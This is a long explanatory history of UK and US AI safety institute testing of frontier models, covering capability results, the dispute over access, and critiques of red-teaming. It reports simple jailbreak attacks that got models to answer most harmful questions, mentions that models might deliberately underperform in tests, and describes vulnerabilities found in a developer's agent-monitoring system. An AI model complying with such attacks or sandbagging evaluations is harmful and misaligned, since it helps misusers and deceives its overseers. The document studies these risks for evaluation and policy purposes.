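Most models did about as well as the experts overall. Green was slightly weaker, and Yellow gave incomplete answers more often. On some topics a model did better than the experts. Purple, for example, combined specialised knowledge in original ways when suggesting experiments. On other topics the models did worse, and they sometimes invented function names when writing code for laboratory robots.

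The comparison has two weak points. Only two experts answered each basic biology question, and three answered those on chemistry and automation. The automatic marker almost never accepted an answer that human markers had rejected, but it was unreliable at judging which answers were partially correct. Its agreement with the human markers on this was only 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha. The human markers reached 0.8 with each other. Yellow's poor result therefore depends partly on how the automatic marker judged partially correct answers, which was its least reliable judgement.

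The questions also tested knowledge, which is different from the ability to carry out an experiment. AISI acknowledged this and said it was running uplift studies and developing longer tasks in scientific planning.

#### Cyber attacks

AISI gave each model 105 capture-the-flag challenges: 83 public ones written for high-school students, 12 public ones for university students, and 10 new ones written by its own experts. Each model had a command line and could write and run programs. It got three attempts at each challenge, and AISI counted the challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

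The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school challenges. On the university challenges, they could sometimes work out what a compiled file did, but they made no progress on the other types of problem. Cryptography was the hardest subject overall.

The private challenges were meant to show whether the models had memorised published solutions. The models did about as well on these as on the public ones, which suggests that they had not. But there were only ten private challenges, so each one changed a model's score by ten percentage points, and this check would have missed a moderate amount of memorisation.

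#### Agent tasks

AISI measured the difficulty of agent tasks by how long they would take a human software expert. Short tasks, such as setting up a web server, would take less than an hour, while long ones, such as building a web application, could take four to twenty hours.

Purple and Blue completed 20 to 40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones, although some runs reached early milestones. Green completed less than 10% of the short tasks. AISI lists Green among the models that attempted the long tasks, but then says it did not assess Green on them.

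On short tasks, the models often made small mistakes, such as syntax errors in their code. On long tasks, they started with good plans but did not test their work enough or correct early mistakes, and they sometimes treated unfinished steps as complete. A better scaffold can catch some of these errors, so the scores are best read as what these models could do with AISI's tools in April 2024.

#### Simple attacks on safeguards

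For the safeguards tests, AISI asked four models harmful questions, some from a public collection called HarmBench and others from its own private set. It first asked the questions directly, without trying to trick the models. Most models rarely complied, but Green answered up to 28% of the private questions.

AISI then used one simple attack for each model. The attacks either put the question into a prepared text or rewrote it in a few steps, and they required only ordinary access to the model. AISI developed each attack on a small set of questions and measured its success on others, so the results do not just reflect tricks that worked on particular questions. With five tries per question, every model complied at least once on almost every question.

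An attack would have been less dangerous if it made a model's answers less accurate as well as more forthcoming. AISI had no reference answers for the harmful questions, so it couldn't mark those answers directly. Instead, it used the same attacks on harmless questions about similar subjects and found no substantial drop in correct answers. This evidence is indirect, but it means that refusals gave little reason to discount the chemistry and biology scores, because someone with a few simple prompts could probably have got most of the same knowledge from the public versions of these models.

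## 2024: access to unreleased models and the first joint reports

AISI had working tests by early 2024, but it could use them on an unreleased model only if the developer gave it access. The companies had agreed to this in principle at Bletchley. Over the following months, journalists and MPs tried to find out which companies were doing it.

### The dispute over access

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta wanted AISI to make clear how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. According to The Verge Today's short summary of that story, *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, AISI already had access to unreleased models, including Google's Gemini Ultra.

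Both questions were fair, since the Bletchley statement had settled neither. A company with a launch date needs to know whether testing will take one week or six. Launching a model after a private warning from AISI would presumably be awkward, even if AISI could not block the launch.

On 17 April, MPs asked the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, which models AISI would test, and she did not confirm any. Two days later, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let AISI test a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to give access to theirs. On 28 May, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) that the reports, if true, would undermine AISI's mission and its ability to increase public trust. It asked the government to name the models AISI had tested before release, summarise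 the findings, and say whether developers had changed anything as a result or had declined to. It also asked for the names of any companies that had refused access, and their reasons.

Earlier that month, AISI had said that it had tested one frontier model before deployment, as the Chancellor had announced in that year's Budget, and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. This is compatible with Politico's story, since AISI would have tested one model if Google DeepMind alone had cooperated. It fits less well with February's *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024), which described testing "models from leading AI companies". Hogarth may have been counting tests that AISI had begun but not finished.

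The committee thought that refusing AISI access to models would violate the reported agreement at Bletchley. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, had told it that nine developers had agreed to pre-deployment testing for the most extreme risks. The published statement was looser, so a company that gave AISI no access would not clearly have broken a promise, though it would have gone against the spirit of the summit.

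Access widened soon afterwards. Anthropic, one of the three companies in Politico's story, let AISI test a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it on 20 June, and AISI shared its results with its American counterpart. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post quoting Anthropic's announcement, suggested that AISI had only very shallow access, because Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned something deeper. That inference relies on what Anthropic didn't say, but the concern is sound, since a brief test with ordinary access can miss a lot.

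In November, Ilott and Leung named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with AISI to test their most advanced models. They did not mention Meta. AISI had evaluated 16 models in its first year, but Ilott and Leung did not list them or say how many it had tested before release.

The government replied to the committee in January 2025, after Labour had replaced the Conservatives. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), a summary for technology lawyers, ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. In a written answer to Parliament that October, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Narayan (2025) still described AISI's testing as voluntary. The testing had covered more than 30 models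 by then.

### The memorandum and the August agreements

Most of the companies AISI wanted to work with were American, so it needed a good relationship with the US government. The Commerce Department had set up a US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) inside NIST. In April 2024, Donelan and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two institutes. The UK government announced on 2 April that the countries would share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models, exchange technical research, and work towards a common approach to testing. They also planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model.

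The memorandum between the UK and US governments could not oblige companies to do anything, and the joint exercise they planned was on a publicly available model. But the memorandum did make it easier for a developer to deal with both countries at once, because the institutes could compare methods and share findings.

On 29 August 2024, US AISI announced its own memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, which would give it access to major new models before and after their public release. US AISI and the companies would also research together how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. US AISI planned to work with AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements gave the US government a chance to test models itself, which Biden's executive order had not done.

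The announcement gave few of the terms. It set no minimum number of days for testing, and it did not explain what would happen if a company and the institute disagreed about a finding. Some of the working arrangements are visible in the two reports that the institutes published later that year:

- **Timing.** In both cases the institutes had what they called a "limited period of access" before release, without giving its length. They shared initial findings with the developer before the model came out. For Claude, they give the public release date as 22 October, but in another passage they date the tested version's release to 10 October. That may be a slip, or it may be the day they received the model, in which case they had less than two weeks.
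- **Depth.** US AISI had a "helpful-only" version of the upgraded Claude, which it used to mark answers in its safeguards tests. It isn't clear whether either institute also used it to measure capabilities.
- **Confidentiality.** The institutes disguised the names of the attacks they used on safeguards. AISI also withheld all of its biology results on Claude.
- **Publication.** The institutes could publish detailed scores under the model's real name, which AISI had not done in May 2024. Whether a company could delay or veto a passage is not public.

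AISI's access still depended on each company's consent, and in 2026 it lost early access to some models.

### The report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, under the same name as the June model. The *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirmed that both institutes had tested it before release. On 19 November, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their results in four domains: biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, but they worked together on the methods and on interpreting the results.

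The two institutes compared the new Sonnet with three models already public: the June Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. This matters because a new model adds less danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. The institutes first adjusted their prompts and tools on separate practice tasks, as AISI did in its own tests.

The table gives the main scores as percentages. The ± figures are one standard error, which mainly reflects how much the average might have changed with a different set of tasks. A dash means the institutes gave no score for that model on that test.

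| Test | New Sonnet | June Sonnet | o1-preview | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 hacking challenges, average single attempt | 26.5 ± 6.6 | 25.3 ± 6.4 | 25.8 ± 6.5 | 19.0 ± 5.4 |
| UK: 29 non-expert hacking tasks, at least one success in ten | 90 | 82 | – | 52 |
| UK: 14 apprentice hacking tasks, at least one success in ten | 36 | 29 | – | 0 |
| US: 9 machine-learning tasks, average score | 57.3 ± 7.3 | 46.2 ± 5.3 | – | 22.5 ± 6.3 |
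| UK: software engineering | 66 | 64 | – | 48 |
| UK: general reasoning | 47 | 29 | – | 35 |

#### Biology

US AISI used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test of practical laboratory skills. The five sets contain 1,166 questions on subjects such as DNA sequences, cloning, and faults in laboratory protocols. LAB-Bench's creators had also collected answers from human experts with PhD-level training.

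The new Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences, and about as well as them on reading tables. It was significantly worse on cloning, protocols and figures. It scored above the experts on sequences when it had a Python interpreter and some standard biology software, but well below them without these tools. The same tools had no clear effect on cloning.

The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* called the biology and safeguards results alarming, but the biology results alone don't justify that much alarm. US AISI did not ask about biological weapons, acknowledged that a model can do well on multiple-choice questions by eliminating wrong answers, and recommended uplift studies in real laboratories. AISI may have had more direct evidence that it did not publish.

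#### Cyber attacks

AISI gave the model 47 capture-the-flag challenges, 15 of them public and 32 private. Experts rated each challenge by who could be expected to solve it, such as a technical non-expert (for example, a software engineer with no security training) or an apprentice with one to three years of experience in security. The new Sonnet did best at both of these levels, but it solved only one more apprentice challenge than the June Sonnet, five compared with four. Every model failed the three challenges rated above apprentice level.

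AISI also tested how much human help the model needed when it failed, with a tester giving it hints or correcting its course. On one hard task, the model found two of three vulnerabilities but could not exploit the third, a cryptographic flaw, even with more hints. On another, the tester supplied the right strategy and a partly written program, but the model still failed to produce a working exploit. These results suggest that an attacker with some knowledge could not easily have made up for what the model lacked on these tasks.

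US AISI used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. The new Sonnet solved 13 of them in at least one of ten attempts, and the best comparison model solved 14. No model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. Giving the new Sonnet more steps would probably not have helped much, since cutting its limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered its success rate by less than one percentage point.

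#### Software and AI development

The institutes tested models' AI development skills partly because a model that is bad at hacking might still help someone build one that is good at it. US AISI used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which an agent must improve a machine-learning program, such as one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% means no improvement on a simple baseline, and 100% usually means matching the best human entry on a public leaderboard.

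The new Sonnet's average score was 11 points above the June Sonnet's, but with only nine tasks the difference was not statistically significant. Its standard error is about nine points if the two scores are treated as independent. AISI found a clearer improvement in general reasoning, which included finding information on the web and interpreting data. It warned that it had not run some tasks the intended number of times and might have recorded some technical faults as model failures.

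#### Safeguards

Without any attack, the new Sonnet refused or gave no useful answer to almost all of US AISI's harmful requests. The institutes then tried several attacks, most of them based on methods already public. One attack, which AISI had developed against the June Sonnet, got the new model to comply with 78% of harmful questions on the first try and 98% at least once in five tries. It did not noticeably reduce the model's accuracy on harmless science questions. AISI also tested the model as an agent with tools, and a simple template raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%.

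US AISI used a language model to score how useful the answers were, from 1 to 5. Under each of US AISI's four main attacks, at least half of the answers scored 4 or 5, meaning they were detailed and covered the request well. However, US AISI had tuned the scoring model on only 50 examples, which its staff had graded without a fixed set of rules.

It is hard to tell from these results whether Anthropic had strengthened the model since June. The attack that AISI had tuned on the June Sonnet worked on the first try 99% of the time against that model and 78% of the time against the new one. The drop could reflect stronger safeguards, or it could be because attacks generally work best on the model they were made for. Of two other public attacks, one worked better against the new model than against the June one, and the other worked less well.

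AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, and both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models. They tested only the refusals built into the model, so the results don't show how well Anthropic watched for suspicious use and closed accounts.

### The report on o1

According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their joint report on it the same month. They tested o1 on biology, cyber attacks, and software and AI development, again using LAB-Bench, Cybench, MLAgentBench and AISI's own tasks. This time they compared the model with four others, including the upgraded Claude, which had since been released.

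They did not report on safeguards. The version they had lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public one, so they could have learned little about the released product from a safeguards test.

The early version also made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output, which could make an agent fail a task it could otherwise complete. The testers changed their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. Some problems remained after the first full run, so they made more changes and ran all the tests again. They warned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher, and they made no claims about any other version of o1.

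On Cybench, o1 solved 45% of the challenges in at least one of ten attempts, against 35% for the best comparison model. With 40 challenges, each figure has a standard error of about eight points, so the lead is only suggestive. On AISI's non-expert tasks, o1 solved 79%, against 90% for the best comparison model, and on the apprentice tasks both solved 46%. The two institutes' results therefore differ somewhat on whether o1 was better at hacking than the comparison models, which is a good reason to use more than one set of tasks.

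The report also gives some accidental evidence of how much a score depends on the testers' setup. The best comparison model solved an average of 30% of Cybench challenges per attempt, while in the November report none of the same four comparison models scored above 26.5%. The difference probably comes mostly from changes to the testers' software, and it is about as large as many of the gaps between models.

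US AISI also had specialists from its own staff, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency read through records of the models' attempts, a check it had not described in the Claude report. They judged how realistic the tasks were and where the models were strong or weak. Reviewers can use such records to tell whether a model that missed the flag nearly succeeded or never understood the problem.

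In both reports the institutes called their findings preliminary and warned against taking them as a sign that a model was safe or fit for release. They expected users to find ways to get more out of the models than the testers had in the time available. The institutes had also spent far less on running the models than it would cost to pay people to do the same work, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

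### What the tests changed

There is no public sign that either institute's findings delayed or altered a release. Anthropic and OpenAI both received initial findings before launch, so they had some chance to act on them. The institutes published their reports after launch, four weeks after in Claude's case. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the company's own safety report, mentions the government tests but leaves out the results.

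The safeguards findings on Claude are the most likely place to find an effect, because they describe a fault that a developer could try to fix. The institutes said the model they tested was the one Anthropic put on sale, and they published the weaknesses without reporting a fix. This suggests that Anthropic released the model with most of the weaknesses still present. The evidence is not conclusive, because the institutes also cautioned that an updated version might give different results, and Anthropic could have improved its monitoring instead of the model.

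The released version of o1 differed from the one the institutes tested. The institutes described the protections missing from the test version as ones OpenAI already planned to add, so the difference isn't evidence of their influence either.

To find out whether a test changed a release, an outsider would need to know the planned launch date, what the testers told the company and when, and how the model changed afterwards. The Commons committee had asked for part of this information in May 2024, namely what developers had changed and what they had refused to change. The joint reports contained detailed scores for two named models, but not this information. Companies might also fix problems in advance because they expect a government test, and outsiders would have even less evidence of those fixes.

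The tests could still have been useful without changing either release. Ilott and Leung described the tests' main purpose as giving governments a factual basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". The finding that the new Claude was about as good at hacking as the models already on sale served that purpose, even though it gave ministers no reason to act.

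## 2024: objections to relying on government tests

While the two institutes were testing Claude and o1, other researchers questioned how much such tests could show. Most critics thought governments relied on them too heavily. Companies, by contrast, worried that state testing would slow them down and expose their secrets.

### A loose standard

Executive Order 14110 made developers report red-team results, but Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that people don't agree on what a red-team test is. The paper compared six exercises, on models including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and reviewed 104 research papers. Some exercises gave crowdworkers 30 to 50 minutes per task, while others lasted six or seven months. Testers with little time tended to go back to whatever harmful output was easiest to produce. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of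 what the testers had found.

Feffer and colleagues also found the order's definition of red-teaming very vague. They thought that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater", a visible precaution that reassures people without making them much safer.

Feffer and colleagues' own evidence also supports red-teaming, since in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A loosely defined exercise can uncover surprises even if its results are a poor basis for comparing companies. They proposed a list of questions for organisers to answer, such as which version of the model they are testing, what resources the testers have and who will see the findings. A legal standard that required answers to these questions would avoid much of the problem.

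The objection therefore counts more against the order's reporting duty than against AISI, which writes its questions and marking guidance in advance. But it does apply to AISI's expert red-teaming, where specialists usually try each scenario only once.

### Why a clean result proves little

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound, since a model may fail by chance or because testers did not elicit its abilities well.

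Chance is the easier part to calculate. Suppose testers run the hospital-hacking model 100 times, independently, and it never gets into the network. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 100 failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. At 95% confidence, the testers can rule out only values of p that make this probability less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 0.03. The model may therefore succeed about 3% of the time, and at that rate an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting in at least once.

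For large numbers of runs there is a shortcut called the rule of three: divide 3 by the number of runs.

| Runs without a success | Highest success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In 2024 the US institute gave models ten attempts at each Cybench challenge. A model that failed all ten might still solve the challenge about a quarter of the time. That estimate assumes that the runs resemble what attackers will try, and 100 failures against one network are weak evidence about a different network. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) pointed out that readers cannot make such an estimate when a developer reports a 0% success rate without the number of trials.

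Clean results still have some value. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much by comparing a model that gives harmful answers at a certain rate with one that does so half as often. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts cuts the odds that the tested model is the worse one by a factor of about 14. If the higher rate is 0.1%, the same result cuts those odds by less than a quarter. A test of ordinary size can therefore give decent evidence about common harms but very little about rare ones, which may include the catastrophes that governments most want to rule out.

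Elicitation is a harder problem because a better setup can raise a model's success rate, while repeating a test only measures the rate for the existing setup more precisely. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. Barnett and Thiergart report that when another team gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

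Skilled elicitation also makes a failed attack more informative. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a red-team campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safer one. If the dangerous model answered one in 1,000 prompts from a fixed list harmfully and the safer one answered one in 2,000 harmfully, one failed campaign would be as strong evidence that the tested model is the safer one as roughly 4,400 of those prompts with no harmful answers.

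A fairly good reply to the objection, for misuse, is that testers don't have to find everything a model can do, only more than an attacker would. Barnett and Thiergart accepted this in principle, because developers can give testers a version without safeguards and let them fine-tune it. They thought testers could probably outperform amateurs but might not match a hostile state. Testers also lose their advantage if someone steals the weights.

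The reply doesn't work for a model that acts on its own, since the model might use abilities that no tester had discovered, or deliberately do badly in tests. Barnett and Thiergart also doubted that tests would give enough warning about the next model. Companies' safety policies assume that a weaker form of a dangerous ability will appear before a stronger one, but the two could arrive together. AISI tries to measure how close a model is to such an ability by giving it partial credit for milestones in tasks the model can't yet finish, which helps if progress is gradual.

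AISI itself wrote in October 2024 that the science was "too nascent" for evaluations to serve as certification. This objection rules out treating a clean result as proof of safety, but tests can still be used to find dangers.

### How much the testers can see

Testers who see only a model's inputs and outputs may miss problems that they could find by looking inside it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished four kinds of access:

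- **Black-box:** testers send inputs and read the outputs.
- **Grey-box:** they also see some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.
- **White-box:** they can examine the weights and internal calculations, and fine-tune the model.
- **Outside-the-box:** they get information about how the company built the model, including its training data and internal test results.

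Testers with white-box access can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to get past a model's refusal, while black-box testers have to search by trial and error. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used prompts found by running such calculations on an openly available model.

White-box access can also provide some evidence that a model lacks a particular flaw. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester can only look for flattery in conversations, while a white-box tester could check whether the model's internal state differs at all between conservative and liberal users. If it doesn't, the model has no basis for treating them differently. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and hard to apply thoroughly to large models.

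*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box tests because they show how the system behaves, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when testers need more, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. The access AISI asked companies for, which included fine-tuning through a remote interface, falls between black-box and full access.

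Short testing periods limit what testers can do, whatever kind of access they have. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, their paper, suggests that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, and that white-box access might be more suitable when a model is a large step forward or when its release depends on the results.

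Some dangers are in a company's own systems and can't be found by testing the model remotely. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic used to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, meaning one that gives outsiders access similar to an employee's. Working on site doesn't guarantee full access, however. During a second assessment that summer, testers spent six days at OpenAI but could not query the model they were investigating.

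These cases support Casper and colleagues on the value of deeper access, although neither was a government test. Their objection is strongest when testers want to show that a danger is absent or that a company's precautions work. It is weaker when testers have already found a dangerous ability, since they can observe a model breaking into a network without seeing inside it.

### The model and the product

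The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute, argued in *Safety first?* (2024) that testing a model reveals little about the products built on it. Small changes to a product can alter the model's behaviour or override its safeguards. Government testers were therefore open to a "bait-and-switch", in which the public received a different version from the one they had tested. The version of o1 that the UK and US AI safety institutes tested later that year did differ from the released one, though they disclosed this in their report.

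The Ada Lovelace Institute also compared AI models with drugs and car engines. Regulators know roughly how people will use an engine, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for one test to cover. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that one company uses to draft emails and another to screen job applicants, and argues that each finding should apply only to a particular version and use. Microsoft's red team already tries to imitate real attacks on whole systems, as described in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025).

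Testing the model itself makes sense for weapons and cyber attacks, however. An attacker with direct access to the model can bypass the products built around it, and a dangerous ability in one model may affect hundreds of products. The objection is much stronger for everyday uses. Testing the underlying model cannot show whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly, because that also depends on the employer's instructions and on what recruiters do with the rankings. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to work with industry regulators on testing such uses.

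### Harms outside the tests

AISI's main priorities were also open to criticism. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought that existing methods were especially bad at measuring how AI affects minority groups, and that people who might be harmed had little say in designing the tests. Neither of the 2024 joint reports covered discrimination. Two years later, Kalkar and colleagues still found that plans for independent evaluation focused on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

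AISI said it chose the risks that could do the most harm, areas where government had special expertise, and work that others were not already doing. The research literature gives this some support. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, so outsiders were already studying offensive text. Few of those outsiders could have used secret intelligence about weapons.

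But hate speech is a different problem from a biased decision about a job or a loan. AISI's early experiment on career advice suggests that a government tester can look for such bias at fairly low cost. Laws such as New York City's, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, can also help. AISI's priorities were reasonable for a small institute with access to secret information, but its results could not support a general claim that a model was safe for the public.

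### Testing by invitation

An institute that needs a company's permission to test may be reluctant to upset it. The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the voluntary arrangement during the access dispute of 2024. Kalkar and colleagues wrote in 2026 that independent evaluation still "relies on the goodwill" of a few companies. Outside researchers are in a weaker position than AISI. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), those who probe models without an invitation risk losing access or facing legal threats.

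AISI is independent in some important ways. Taxpayers fund it, whereas developers often pay private evaluators, and it chooses which risks to examine. It has also published critical findings. In November 2024 it reported that the new Claude's safeguards were weak, and Anthropic still let it test Claude Sonnet 4.5 the following year.

Outsiders would find it hard to see any effect of dependence. Testers might accept a short deadline or leave a passage out of a report, and a company can choose not to submit a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts in the field own shares in frontier developers. It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit. Such rules would reduce the influence of money and career hopes, but AISI would still need a legal right of access to test a model if the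 company refused.

### What follows from a bad result

Even if a test finds a serious danger, the company may not act on it. For *Under the radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from companies, universities, evaluation firms and civil society, who said that test results did not always affect companies' practices or release decisions. Feffer and colleagues studied six testing exercises, none of which led the developer to decide against releasing the model. They also pointed out that a company's own testers may never recommend stopping a release, while outsiders who might recommend it usually can't enforce it.

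A company that released a model after a bad test result may have fixed the problem first. But companies often published too little about what they changed for outsiders to judge whether the fixes had worked.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to give AISI and other regulators the power to demand access to models and block their release, as drug regulators can, and said a testing regime was "only meaningful" with such powers. Two months later, its own report ranked the ways governments could use evaluations by how workable they were at the time, with exploratory research first, investigations of particular companies second, and licensing or mandatory testing before release last. That ranking is a good reason for caution, because regulators who relied on the tests of 2024 to block releases might have held back harmless models and approved dangerous ones whose capabilities testers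 had failed to elicit properly.

Test findings can have consequences short of a ban. The thresholds AISI was defining could trigger agreed precautions. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that a named senior employee have to respond to the findings, and that the company publish which recommendations it will adopt. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board, and in time to a government body. Some US states have since passed laws on outside checks. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. California's law of September 2026 lets the state approve independent verifiers but doesn't require developers to use them.

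The critics are right that a company could ignore AISI's findings, which weakens the case for relying on voluntary tests. Requiring companies to respond publicly to the findings would solve part of this problem, even if the tests aren't good enough to decide which models people may buy.

### Delay, leaks and licensing

Industry and free-market critics, by contrast, say that state testing slows releases, exposes secrets and may grow into a licensing system. Some of these problems are real. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues accept that longer evaluations take up staff time and can interfere with release schedules. They also describe several ways secrets could leak. A tester who studies a company's safeguards learns how to get around them, and one who works with several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Even the word probabilities that grey-box testers see can reveal a model's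 size.

In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this unsubstantiated. They proposed letting testers run white-box methods through a remote interface that never releases the weights, or work in secure rooms at the company, much as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. They also said a developer's own employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, because rivals regularly try to recruit them. AISI gives each main company and each pre-deployment test a code name and limits information to named staff who need it, which reduces the risk of leaks but can't remove it.

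Government testing appears to have caused little delay in 2024, when there was no public sign that it held up a release. But the tests were quick partly because they were limited. White-box methods, tests of finished products and uplift studies would all take longer, so the objection about delay becomes stronger if governments adopt the more thorough testing that other critics want.

The fear of licensing also has some basis, since the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for approval powers. It estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and thought industry might have to pay through fees or levies. Large companies could afford these charges more easily than small ones. However, Parliament would have had to pass a law to give AISI such powers, and MPs who opposed licensing could have voted against it and still supported voluntary tests.

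## 2024 to January 2025: the US order in practice and its end

President Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make developers of the largest AI models report to the government. Commerce met that deadline with a single survey and then worked on a permanent rule.

### The survey of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls and studies defence industries, issued the survey on 26 January 2024. BIS later explained in the Federal Register (2024) that the survey was mandatory for companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. According to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), Commerce Secretary Raimondo had said at a Stanford event that companies would have to report models that used a large amount of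 computing power, along with their safety testing. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), a fact sheet published three days after the survey, stressed the safety test results.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies sent BIS detailed red-team results or a few general sentences. In July 2024 Holmes (2024), in *AI disclosures*, asked NIST under the Freedom of Information Act for the reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others had sent. NIST replied, but the published correspondence contains no company's report. NIST may not have had any, since BIS ran the survey. The Defense Production Act also forbids officials to publish answers to such a survey unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

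### The proposed reporting rule

On 9 September 2024 BIS proposed to replace the survey, which it now called a pilot, with regular reports. The proposal covered any US company, university or individual that was doing either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- running an AI training process that used more than 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication
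- acquiring or building a computing cluster that could theoretically perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second

A cluster at the second limit, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would take about 12 days to reach the first limit (10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds), and longer in practice.

Both figures came from Biden's order, which had set them as temporary thresholds. But BIS raised the minimum speed of the network connecting a cluster's machines from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and dropped the condition that the machines all be in one data centre. It also moved models trained mainly on biological data, which had a threshold a thousand times lower, to a separate survey.

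Companies would have notified BIS every quarter, on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fill any gaps in its answers and seven days to clarify them. A company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

Suppose the company behind the hospital-hacking model planned to start a training run above the threshold in September. It would have had to tell BIS by 15 April, before there was a model to test. If it finished training in November, red-teamed the model in December and released it on 5 January, its next notice would have been due ten days after the release. It would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions, so it could have sent its red-team results in mid-February, about six weeks after the release.

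The questions had to cover the same subjects as the order: training plans, security, ownership of model weights, and red-team results. BIS could add other subjects, so it could have asked about chemical weapons, which the order's interim list had left out. But the proposal did not require anyone to run a red-team test.

BIS connected the reports to defence more carefully than Biden had. It argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software were starting to build AI models into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed, how reliably they worked, how well companies protected them and what an enemy might do with them. This answers part of Mehra's objection that the order had little to do with the purpose of the Defense Production Act, although no court ever ruled on that objection.

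Commenters disagreed about whether the proposal went too far. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds (Omaar, 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). Palisade Research, an AI safety group, wanted BIS to ask for more, including interviews with companies' employees, forecasts of when dangerous abilities would appear, and summaries that a non-expert could read.

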